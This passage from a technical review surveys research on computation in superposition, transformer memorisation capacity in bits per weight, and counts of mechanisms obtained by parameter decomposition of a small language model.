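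One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so a network without superposition would compute 50 and ignore the other 50. The error from ignoring a function is zero when x is negative and x² when it is positive, which averages 1/6 per active input. With half the functions ignored, the average is 0.0833. In a forum post, Jai, Sara and colleagues reported an error of about 0.06 for the trained network. The network also treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

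*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular (any two typically overlap by about 0.03), so the residual connection adds a little of every active input to every other output. The neurons have to cancel this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small corrections.

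Including M in the target makes it easier to beat 0.0833, even though the network has more to compute. Fifty neurons cannot process 100 inputs without mixing them. Mixing is normally an error, but here the target also contains some, and training can find weights whose mixing resembles M. The trained weights are consistent with this explanation. The product of the outgoing and incoming weight matrices has entries that correlate strongly with those of M, and the neurons mostly use the 50 directions in which M is strongest.

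Bhagat and colleagues also varied M directly. Without M, the trained network's error on sparse inputs was no lower than 0.0833. The error fell as M grew, but only until M's typical entry reached about 0.03. The network still needed M after training had found a good solution. When they removed M from a trained network and continued training, the error immediately rose to at least that of a network that ignores half the functions.

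### Why squared error gives no reason to share neurons

Linda and Phil trace the problem to the squared error that these networks minimise. The three-colour example shows why. Suppose exactly one of red, green and blue is on, and the network has two middle neurons and a plain linear readout with no ReLU after it. It could store the colours in three ways:

- Red and green get a neuron each, and blue gets none. When blue is on, its output is wrong by 1.
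- Red gets a neuron, and green and blue share the other. When green or blue is on, both outputs read 1/2.
- The colours use the three triangle directions, with the outputs scaled by 2/3. The active colour reads 2/3 and the others read −1/3, so every output is wrong by 1/3.

| Arrangement | Average squared error, summed over outputs | Average fourth power of the error, summed over outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
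| One colour ignored | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two colours share a neuron | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Triangle | 1/3 | 1/27 |

Squared error gives a three-way tie, while the fourth power favours the triangle because it penalises one large error more than several small ones.

Linda and Phil found the same tie for four features in three dimensions. They suspect that it holds for every arrangement that uses all the available dimensions, as long as only one feature is on. They are right, because with the best linear readout, the network projects the T possible inputs onto a D-dimensional subspace, and the squared errors over all T inputs add up to T − D for any such subspace.

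When several features can be on at once, superposition can do worse than storing fewer features exactly. If each of 100 features is on 2% of the time, storing them all as random directions in 50 dimensions gives about a third more squared error than storing half of them exactly, according to formulas from a commenter on Jai and colleagues' post.

The networks of Elhage and colleagues did learn superposition when trained with squared error, but unlike the compressed-computation network, they had a ReLU after the readout. In the triangle, this ReLU removes both false readings, so the active colour doesn't have to be scaled down and the error is zero.

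Linda came across the problem while training networks to hold more tiny circuits than they had neurons. She added noise to the inputs to make each circuit use somewhat fewer neurons, but the circuits shrank to almost as few neurons as possible, and the network lost its superposition. In later tests with three to five features in two dimensions, squared error produced no consistent arrangement. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, arguably produced the clearest superposition when one feature was on. The failure with squared error is therefore weak evidence about language models.

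### A version that shares its neurons

Another commenter on Jai and colleagues' post suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did this by training on the fourth power of the error. They also removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), with no mixing.

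The network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that computes half of them exactly and ignores the rest. Training with loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly over the functions. When trained with squared error, the same network learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50.

The incoming weights fall into two clear groups. Each input has a weight of about 0.34 to five to seven of the neurons and about −0.02 to all the others. The neurons with the larger weight form the input's codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

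If one input is 0.5 and the rest are zero, the neurons in its codeword each receive about 0.17. The other neurons receive −0.01, which their ReLUs set to zero. If the input is −0.5, the codeword's neurons output zero and the others receive only about 0.01 each. The network can therefore recover ReLU(x) from the codeword's neurons.

The outgoing weights are close to a scaled version of the incoming weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Because the codewords overlap little, the network reads each function from roughly the neurons in its codeword. The outputs are about 19% too small, which makes the active functions somewhat less accurate but reduces leakage into the much more numerous inactive ones.

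Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description in two ways. First, they moved the activations that one input produced in its codeword to the codeword of another input. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the second input's output was then the largest. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the input, and the exact sizes of their activations matter little.

Second, they rebuilt the network using only its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained one. They then replaced the learned codewords with designed ones that assigned five neurons to each input and ten inputs to each neuron. With these codewords, the loss was 1.67 times the trained network's, and it fell to 1.12 times after they rearranged the codewords to overlap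 as little as possible.

The remaining gap comes from details that they only partly understand. For example, neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, but the number of codewords accounts for only about two thirds of the variation in those weights.

### Saving neurons by spending weights

This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, in the sense that the network computes more functions than it has neurons. It still has far more parameters than functions. It computes two functions per neuron, but its two 50 × 100 matrices contain 10,000 weights, or 100 per function.

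The trained network even uses more weights than it would need without superposition. If each function had its own neuron, it would need one incoming and one outgoing weight, so 100 functions would need 100 neurons and 200 non-zero weights. In the trained network, the codewords alone contain about 550 large incoming weights, and reading them takes a similar number of outgoing weights, so the network has half as many neurons but more than five times as many large weights.

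The 100 functions are also the same function applied to different inputs, and the experiment with designed codewords shows that almost any pattern with little overlap works. Specifying the whole task therefore takes very few bits, so the information bound, T × h ≤ N × b, hardly constrains this network.

Gibson found similar codes in a network trained on a different task. The input contains a few items from a long list, each with a random strength, and the network should give these items equal probability and all others almost none. The trained network used much the same scheme as Gibson's hand-set Bloom filter, with a set of neurons for each item. The incoming weights again fell into two groups, and the outgoing weights followed exactly the same sets.

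Occasionally the active items' sets of neurons together cover the whole set of an inactive item. The trained network then divides the probability about equally among the correct items and the false one. This mistake is more likely when the active items' sets overlap less, because together they then cover more neurons. Overlap between items that are active together therefore helps, whereas superposition usually works best when features overlap as little as possible.

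Gibson has not fully explained why the probabilities are so nearly equal, and does not claim that language models use Bloom filters. As in the compressed-computation network, the list can have more items than the network has neurons, but not more than it has weights, because each item adds its own weights.

### A dense solution for every pair

Training can also spread a computation over all the neurons. Newgas trained networks on the universal AND, the task for which Hänni and colleagues had designed a sparse solution. In the standard setting, the network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of which were on, with a trained linear readout for the AND of each pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs, or about five per neuron.

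In the trained network, each neuron reads every input, with one of two weights. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

| Weights on inputs 1 and 2 | Neither on | Only input 1 on | Only input 2 on | Both on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
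| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of the two inputs. Other combinations of the rows give other functions, such as XOR.

In the dense solution, a third active input disturbs every neuron, but the readout averages over all 1,000 of them. In the sparse design, each neuron is less noisy, but only the few neurons that read both inputs contribute to a given AND. By Newgas's approximate calculation, doubling the number of neurons divides the variance of the error by 2 in the dense solution, but only by about √2 in the sparse design. The dense solution therefore does better when few inputs are on. With ten or more inputs on, training often found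 poor solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

Training spread the computation over all the neurons, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. This sharing occurred with a squared-error loss, but Newgas's version gave extra weight to the rare cases in which one or both inputs of a pair were on.

As Newgas points out, the experiment limits the number of neurons but still has plenty of weights. The readout has an output for each ordered pair of inputs, including unused ones, so it alone contains 10 million weights, or about 2,000 for each distinct AND. Most of the task-specific computation also happens in the readout. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values, training found a similar readout, and the two-valued weights that the first layer otherwise learns improved the loss only by a constant factor.

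### Independent clauses and the onset of errors

In the ReLU and universal-AND tasks, the network must compute every function, and all the functions are alike. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) uses random logical formulas instead. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is the AND of a few of the inputs. The network has one output, which should be on if at least one clause is true.

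In a small example with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and eight two-input clauses, training produced the channels of Adler and Shavit's design, in which both inputs of an AND feed the same set of neurons. Among the neurons that increased the output, the two inputs of each clause had almost identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for instance, both had positive weights to the same six neurons. Other neurons lowered the output when only one input of a clause was on.

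Adler and colleagues used these patterns to recover the formula without running the network. They took the absolute values of the incoming weights and matched each input with the one whose values correlated most strongly with its own. Given enough training data, this nearly always recovered the entire formula.

The channels overlapped even though 16 neurons were enough to give each of the eight clauses separate neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to find overlapping arrangements because there are more of them. Shared neurons are therefore poor evidence that a network has too few neurons to avoid sharing.

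To measure capacity, they used networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and gradually added clauses of four inputs each to the formula. At each network size, errors began when there were about as many clauses as neurons. They acknowledge that these networks do not really achieve superposition.

The paper attributes the apparent limit of one clause per neuron to the number of useful weights. A clause needs neurons that give positive weights to all four of its inputs. About half of the neurons increase the output, and about half of the weights into those neurons are positive. With j neurons and ℓ inputs, this leaves about jℓ/4 useful weights, enough for jℓ/16 groups of four. Errors began when there were fewer than about two groups per clause, or more than about jℓ/32 clauses.

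The capacity formula allows jℓ/32 clauses for j neurons with ℓ inputs each, or one clause for every 32 incoming weights. With 32 inputs, that is one clause per neuron. If the formula holds more generally, 32 neurons with 64 inputs could handle about 64 clauses, or two per neuron. The published capacity tests always used 32 inputs, so they don't show whether the limit depends on the number of neurons or the number of weights.

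Because the clauses are random, one can compare this capacity with the information bound. There are 35,960 possible clauses of four inputs, so specifying a set of 32 takes about 366 bits, or 11.4 bits per clause. A network with 32 neurons has 1,089 parameters, including biases, which could hold about 3,900 bits at 3.6 bits each. Errors therefore began when the clauses used less than a tenth of those bits. However, the network has to compute the clauses as well as store them, and other training methods might have fitted more.

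### More neurons with the same number of weights

A more direct way to compare the two limits is to change the number of neurons while keeping the number of weights fixed. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) did this by splitting neurons in two. Each new neuron keeps half of the original's incoming weights, and the rest are set to zero. Both new neurons need outgoing weights, which adds to the total, so they remove the smallest weights in the network to keep the number of non-zero weights the same, then continue training.

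One example had eight clauses of four inputs and eight neurons, which they split into 16:

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split with each clause's inputs kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

All three networks have the same number of non-zero weights. The improvement seems to come from less interference. Two clauses can interfere in a neuron that reads all eight of their inputs. If a new neuron reads a random half of the inputs, the chance that it reads those eight is about 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the number of neurons where two clauses can interfere falls by a factor of about 128.

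A neuron must still receive all four of a clause's inputs to detect the clause by itself. With a random split, the chance of that is about 1 in 16, which leaves about one suitable neuron per clause, and some clauses may have none. This may be why keeping the clauses together works so much better.

That better split also contains information about the task, because the researchers used their knowledge of the clauses to decide where to put the zeros. A fair count of storage would include those positions. The random split used no such knowledge and still raised accuracy by ten percentage points, so it is cleaner evidence.

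Kong and colleagues found similar gains in image classifiers. The gains were largest when the original network had few neurons, and in some cases accuracy doubled. Grouping inputs by their learned weights did no better than splitting them at random. The gains were generally smaller in a control with the same number of neurons and non-zero weights but overlapping sets of inputs, so adding neurons alone does not explain the improvement.

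The number of neurons therefore limited accuracy in these small networks, since adding neurons raised accuracy without any additional non-zero weights. But the number of weights also limited accuracy in some cases. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, splitting 32 neurons into 128 gave about the same accuracy as an ordinary network with 20% more weights. The advantage of splitting neurons also shrank in wider networks, unless the number of categories grew too.

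### Untested depth and unused weights

Nearly all these experiments use a single layer of ReLU neurons followed by a readout, so they avoid the largest error in the packing constructions, which appears only from the second layer onwards. Kong and colleagues used a five-layer classifier for one image task, but they measured its accuracy rather than the number of functions it computed.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition would persist through several layers and whether training would produce layers that correct errors. Borobia and colleagues cite separate work in which the same two researchers disturbed the activations of large language models and found evidence of such correction. That evidence is encouraging, but it does not show how many circuits the correction allows.

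None of these experiments filled a network's weights with independently chosen circuits. The networks trained on random clauses came closest, but they reached their limit with most of their information capacity unused. A stronger test would train a network with several layers on a growing number of unrelated circuits until it failed, and would include the input and readout weights in the parameter count.

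Small networks can use much more of their capacity when they only have to memorise. Boris the Brave's *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a network trained to output the entry at a given row and column in a table of random zeros and ones. It learned about two bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the author's best hand-made design. Each entry is one bit, so the network stores about two independent entries per parameter. It computes more functions than it has parameters only if every entry counts as a separate function.

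## Measured storage capacity of trained transformers

The figure of 3.6 usable bits per weight comes from experiments in which researchers train transformers, the networks behind current language models, on random data and calculate how much of it the weights store. The figure is near the top of the published range, and measurements from 2026 are lower.

### Measurements from 2026

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained networks to predict the next bit in 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. They counted a whole sequence as memorised once a network got 90% of it right. The networks memorised 5,000 to 10,000 sequences per million weights, or 0.5 to 1 bit per weight.

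Some sequences appeared far more often than others, as words do in ordinary text. In the longer training runs, the 10,000th most common sequence appeared only about 420 times, which is few compared with other studies and probably explains part of the low figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 0.8 bits per weight, for networks that memorised random labels.

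Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained much more thoroughly and got about 2.1 bits per weight. Their facts were random triples of a subject, a relation and an object, in the same form as (Paris, capital of, France). For each set of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact, allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data and searching at length for good training settings. The measured capacity stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight for sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts.

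The paper's main result is that the number of facts grows exponentially with the network's width. The largest set of facts needed a width of only 19, but that network still has more than six weights per fact. Most of them are in its embedding table (the list of vectors that stand for the entities and relations), which has 19 numbers for each of 16,643 entities and relations, or about 316,000 weights, all set by training. The network has only 4,617 other weights. Counting only those would give 11 facts, or 152 bits, per weight, far more than a 32-bit number can hold.

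Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, and the table held 99% of the weights. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the network needed a width of 45, and the table held about a quarter of the weights. By the paper's formula for the number of weights, the two networks store about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per weight. So the number of bits per weight changes little when most of the facts must be stored outside the table.

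Even these results depend on the training method and the architecture. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the networks had to be much wider. OLMo-3, a newer architecture, learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14. The OLMo-3 result implies at least 2.7 bits per weight, even if OLMo-3 uses separate tables for inputs and outputs.

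### Biographies and random strings

The two best-known measurements are older. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. They chose each person's attributes at random from lists of known length, so the bits are easy to add up. A birth date takes 16.0 bits, a birth city 7.6, a university 8.2, a major 6.6, an employer 8.0 and a pronoun 1, for a total of about 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The biographies also mention the city where the person works, which adds no bits because the employer determines it.

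When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per weight. After 1,000 appearances, models without feedforward layers did about as well, so attention layers can store facts too. Other models used only 8.8% of their weights on any one input, but their capacity per weight was lower by only a factor of 1.3. Storage therefore depends on all the weights, including those idle on most inputs.

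Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the weights after training (quantisation). Rounding from 16 bits to 8 made practically no difference to capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. A weight apparently needs more than 4 bits of precision to store 2 bits of facts, at least with that rounding method.

Biographies contain patterns as well as facts, so Allen-Zhu and Li had to separate the two when counting. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* by using random strings. A model that has learned general rules can complete an ordinary sentence or a sum it has never seen. Random strings follow no rules, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about them.

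Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads), chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token takes 11 bits to specify. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, specifying each token takes only 1 more bit, so the model must contain the other 10, or 640 bits per string. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings. The total rose with the size of the dataset until it reached a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

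The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million weights. With 16-bit weights they stored 3.5 bits per weight on average, although individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. With 32-bit weights the average was 3.8, so doubling the precision added only about 9%. Morris and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports an intermediate figure of 2.9 bits per weight for a two-layer transformer that memorised a random table.

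| Source | What the networks memorised | Bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of 100 bits | 0.5 to 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 appearances | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 appearances | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, no mistakes allowed | 2.0 to 2.2 |
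| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | A random table | 2.9 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |

The number of times each example is repeated in training probably accounts for much of this spread. About 36,000 strings would fill the largest model in Morris and colleagues' main results table, and each string would appear about 57,000 times over a training run of the length they used. The scoring also matters, because Morris and colleagues gave credit for partly memorised strings, while Basareh and colleagues required every answer to be right. In nearly all of these studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the constant of proportionality varies.

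### What a fact costs

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) explains this proportionality with a simple associative memory. Each subject and each answer has a random vector. The D × D weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each fact, each of which maps the subject's vector to the answer's. To look up a fact, one multiplies the matrix by the subject's vector and picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

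The right answer scores about 1. With F facts in the matrix, a wrong answer typically scores about √F/D in either direction, which is the usual noise in a sum of rank-one pieces. If there are M possible answers, the highest of the wrong scores is about √(2 ln M) times as large. A typical look-up therefore works as long as F is below about

D² / (2 ln M)

With D = 1,000 and M = 50,000, this allows about 46,000 facts, or one for every 22 weights. Choosing one of 50,000 answers takes 15.6 bits, so the matrix stores about 0.72 bits per weight. This figure doesn't depend on M, because a longer list of answers leaves room for proportionally fewer facts, each containing more bits. Recalling every fact correctly takes more weights than recalling a typical fact correctly.

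This estimate assumes that every subject has a different answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that such a matrix, or a plain two-layer block, can store a number of facts proportional to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no other method can do much better at limited precision, and that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention weights or the plain block. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without plain layers lose little capacity.

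The number of weights needed to store a fact grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. At 2 bits per weight, a fact with 1,000 possible answers takes about five weights, and one with a million takes about ten.

Storing a fact does not guarantee that the rest of the network can use it. A block formally stores a fact if the right answer scores highest when the block receives the subject's exact vector. Garcia and colleagues put such blocks into a transformer whose attention layer supplied slightly inaccurate vectors, and the transformer answered reliably only when the right answer outscored the others by a clear margin. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) likewise describes a trade-off between how many facts a block holds and how usable they are.

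### From bits to items

A 20-bit item picks one of about a million possibilities, and a 2-bit item picks one of four, such as a person's blood group. For a model with one billion weights, the information bound allows these totals:

| Bits per weight | 20-bit items | 2-bit items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 40 million (0.04 per weight) | 400 million (0.4 per weight) |
| 2 | 100 million (0.1 per weight) | 1 billion (1 per weight) |
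| 3.6 | 180 million (0.18 per weight) | 1.8 billion (1.8 per weight) |

At every measured capacity, a model has many more weights than the number of 20-bit facts it can store. Stored items could outnumber the weights only if they were very small, and only at the higher capacities.

The totals for small items are also less certain, because they depend on the assumption that a network stores small items as efficiently as large ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran the closest test, in which every bit of a sequence is a separate one-bit item. Their networks stored at most about one such item per weight. The much smaller network that Boris the Brave trained on a table of random bits stored about two per weight.

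If every subject has its own embedding, each subject adds weights. The network can then store more items than it has weights only by storing several items about each subject.

Applying these measurements to a billion weights requires extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured much smaller models. The row for 2 bits is the safest of the three because Allen-Zhu and Li's largest models were within a factor of two of that size. Real training data would lower the number of useful facts. With each fact appearing 100 times in training, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times fewer bits of useful facts when seven eighths of the text was junk. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless uses factual capacity to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models.

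### Is a stored fact a mechanism?

After finding how few unrelated circuits fit into their hand-set rotation network, Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq asked how language models can memorise so much. They suggest that many look-ups may share a mechanism. For example, the Eiffel Tower's location and the capital of France are both "Paris", so a network doesn't need to distinguish the two questions once it has recognised them. The same neurons could then handle every question with that answer. They also suspect that look-ups take few steps, which would give errors less chance to build up. They describe both ideas as very early speculation.

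Sharing neurons in this way would reduce the number of mechanisms, but not the number of bits. Specifying the answers to 1,000 random questions, each with ten possible answers, takes about 3,320 bits. The weights have to hold that total whether we describe the network as 1,000 look-ups of 3.3 bits each or as ten groups of 332 bits each.

Facts can be harder to store when they share an answer. In the single-matrix memory, the score for "Paris" is a weighted sum of the D numbers in the subject's vector. This sum has only D weights, so it can separate only about D arbitrary subjects into those whose answer is "Paris" and those whose answer is not. If all the facts share a few answers, the capacity can fall from about D² facts to about D. A network would need a nonlinear layer to map many unrelated subjects to one answer.

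Sharing does save bits when some facts follow from others. Basareh and colleagues tested relations that work in both directions, like "is a sibling of", and relations that combine two others, like "is the grandmother of". Networks storing 360 or more of these facts could be narrower than networks storing the same number of random facts.

The opposite view is that every association is its own mechanism, and the matrix of Nichani and colleagues is a good example. Each fact has its own rank-one piece, and subtracting that piece removes the fact while barely affecting the others. A question about one subject mainly uses one piece, and random facts are independent of one another. If separate use and independence are the criteria, the 46,000 facts in this matrix are 46,000 mechanisms, although the matrix still has 22 weights for each.

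Trained networks can also treat facts as data for a general procedure. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. Each subject's embedding contained the answers for all its relations, added together as overlapping vectors. The plain block picked out the answer for the relation in the question.

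To test this account, they froze a trained network, made up a new set of facts and calculated embeddings to encode them. The frozen network answered many of the new questions correctly without further training. Its plain block therefore contained a reusable selector, and the facts were in the embeddings. When the embeddings were too narrow to hold everything, about 80% of the wrong answers would have been correct for the same subject with a different relation, as expected if the selector failed to separate overlapping answers.

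However, the selector has to be learned. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, networks with random, untrained inner layers stored 0.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.9 when all the weights were trainable.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a reusable part, but their networks stored the data in a different place. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones. The networks learned the new set much faster than the first, so they had learned something general about memorising. When the researchers restored the earlier plain block in a one-layer network that had forgotten the old sequences, the network recovered part of its memory of them, even though its attention weights came from the later training. This suggests that the plain block held the data and that attention performed a function common to both sets. The input consisted only of 0s and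 1s, so individual sequences had no embeddings of their own that could store the data.

Garcia and colleagues used a similar separation to edit facts. They replaced the plain block of a one-layer transformer with one that stored a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, their method scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard measure of editing, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method.

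It is less clear how large language models divide storage between their embeddings and their layers. Most names consist of several tokens, so no single embedding can hold everything about a person. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear probes could read many attributes from the activations for a name, and that they worked better in the middle layers than at the input. Early layers may therefore assemble something like the embeddings of the small network. But a probe can read information that the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence than the frozen-network experiment.

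If facts count as data rather than mechanisms, a network that stores millions of them may have only a few mechanisms for retrieving them. Counting each fact as a mechanism gives a much higher total, but one still below the number of weights unless each fact contains very little information. Memorised facts are therefore unlikely to provide a counterexample to the limit of one mechanism per weight.

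Capacity measurements give only the total amount of information a network stores, so they can't show how many mechanisms it has. Two million bits could be 100,000 facts of 20 bits each, or 1,000 circuits that each take 2,000 bits to specify. Most of these experiments also gave the networks little to do except memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorised less about each passage and began to learn patterns that many passages share.

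## Counts from taking trained language models apart

Researchers have to take a real language model apart to count its mechanisms, and the total depends heavily on the kind of part they look for.

### Pieces that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for vectors in weight space that add up to a network's weights. Any vector can be written as a sum in endless ways, so the parts must meet further conditions. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Removing any combination of the parts it doesn't need, wholly or partly, should barely change the output. Each part should also be simple, since otherwise the whole network could count as one part. Bushnaq and colleagues regard parts that meet these conditions as good candidates for a network's mechanisms.

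Under the "any combination" rule, two parts that add 5 and −5 to the same value both count as needed, because removing both has no effect but removing only one changes the value. Without this rule, a method could make up a separate part for every input, mark it as the only one needed there, and reproduce the network perfectly without revealing anything about how it works.

The approach began in 2025 with *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each part was a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. A thousand parts therefore took as much memory as a thousand copies of the network, so the method was practical only for toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) reduced the memory needed by building parts from rank-one subcomponents of single weight matrices. SPD also trains a helper network to predict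 which subcomponents the network needs for a given input. To check the predictions, it multiplies each subcomponent predicted to be unnecessary by a random number between 0 and 1 and measures how much the output changes.

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire, published adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD uses random multipliers but also searches for the ones that do the most damage. When the researchers trained without this search, an adversary could make the resulting decompositions predict worse than random. They used VPD to decompose a whole language model, which nobody had yet done with APD or SPD.

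### Ten thousand pieces in 28 million weights

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and was trained on a large, varied collection of text. The researchers left out its embedding table, which holds about 38.6 million of the weights. The other 28.3 million are in 24 matrices, six per layer. Of those six, one leads into the layer's 3,072 neurons, one leads out of them, and four belong to attention.

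Bushnaq and colleagues capped the number of subcomponents for each matrix. They report how many survived in each matrix only for the second layer's attention. Subtracting those counts from the layer's total leaves about 462 across its other two matrices.

| Matrix | Size | Subcomponents allowed | Surviving in the second layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Into the neurons | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 | about 462, together with the matrix below |
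| Out of the neurons | 3,072 × 768 | 3,584 | see above |
| Attention, query | 768 × 768 | 512 | 15 |
| Attention, key | 768 × 768 | 512 | 48 |
| Attention, value | 768 × 768 | 1,024 | 226 |
| Attention, output | 768 × 768 | 1,024 | 97 |

A subcomponent survives if its average importance is above one in a million. The others can still have non-zero weights, but the model almost never needs them. In the whole model, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents survived, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

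| Layer | Surviving | Needed per token | Survivors per neuron | Weights per survivor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3,709 | 45 | 1.21 | 1,908 |
| Second | 848 | 19 | 0.28 | 8,347 |
| Third | 1,943 | 50 | 0.63 | 3,643 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92 | 1.13 | 2,039 |
| All | 9,972 | 205 | 0.81 | 2,839 |

So the model has slightly fewer surviving subcomponents than neurons, even though the subcomponent count includes attention, and it has almost 3,000 weights per surviving subcomponent. Counting each of the embedding table's 50,277 vectors as a part too would give about 60,000 parts, still only one for every 1,100 weights in the whole model.

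The VPD counts fit an earlier remark by Lucius Bushnaq that one rarely sees more rank-one pieces in a layer of GPT-2 Small than the layer has neurons. Bushnaq also doubted that real models come anywhere near one circuit per weight. The remark was preliminary and not a published measurement, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Subcomponents of this size could not have come close to one per weight. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes two directions, which together contain 3,840 numbers, and specifying one of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers. If all these numbers were independent and as precise as a weight, the information bound would allow only one subcomponent for every 1,536 to 3,840 weights. The observed figure of one for every 2,839 weights is within this range.

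In the first layer, the surviving subcomponents exceed this limit. Even if as many of them as possible are in the smaller attention matrices, writing them down takes 7.16 million numbers, while the layer has only 7.08 million weights. They therefore can't all be independent and fully precise. Some may resemble one another or work at low precision. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a rarely used subcomponent needs fewer bits because errors in it affect fewer predictions.

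### How much of the model the pieces explain

A count of parts means little if the parts do not reproduce the model. The usual test is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The original model's loss is 2.71, equivalent to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents at full strength, but it rises to 2.94, or about 19 tokens, with only those that the helper network marks as needed. The original model reached that loss after 12% of its training.

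The loss is 2.94 with all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents off, but it improves to 2.84 when they are on at random strengths, so some of them are evidently useful. The 205 subcomponents per token therefore don't fully account for what the model does.

The search for damaging multipliers gives a worse result. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the predictions of the original and the altered model, which is zero if they agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So some ways of removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents badly damage the model.

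Errors in the decomposition may not explain all of this. In the constructions that pack many circuits into one network, inactive circuits add noise with random signs, most of which cancels. An adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, and the remaining noise would add up. A test with an unlimited adversary would therefore reject even a correct decomposition of such a network. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem by making the adversary use the same multipliers for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. They do not know how much robustness to require.

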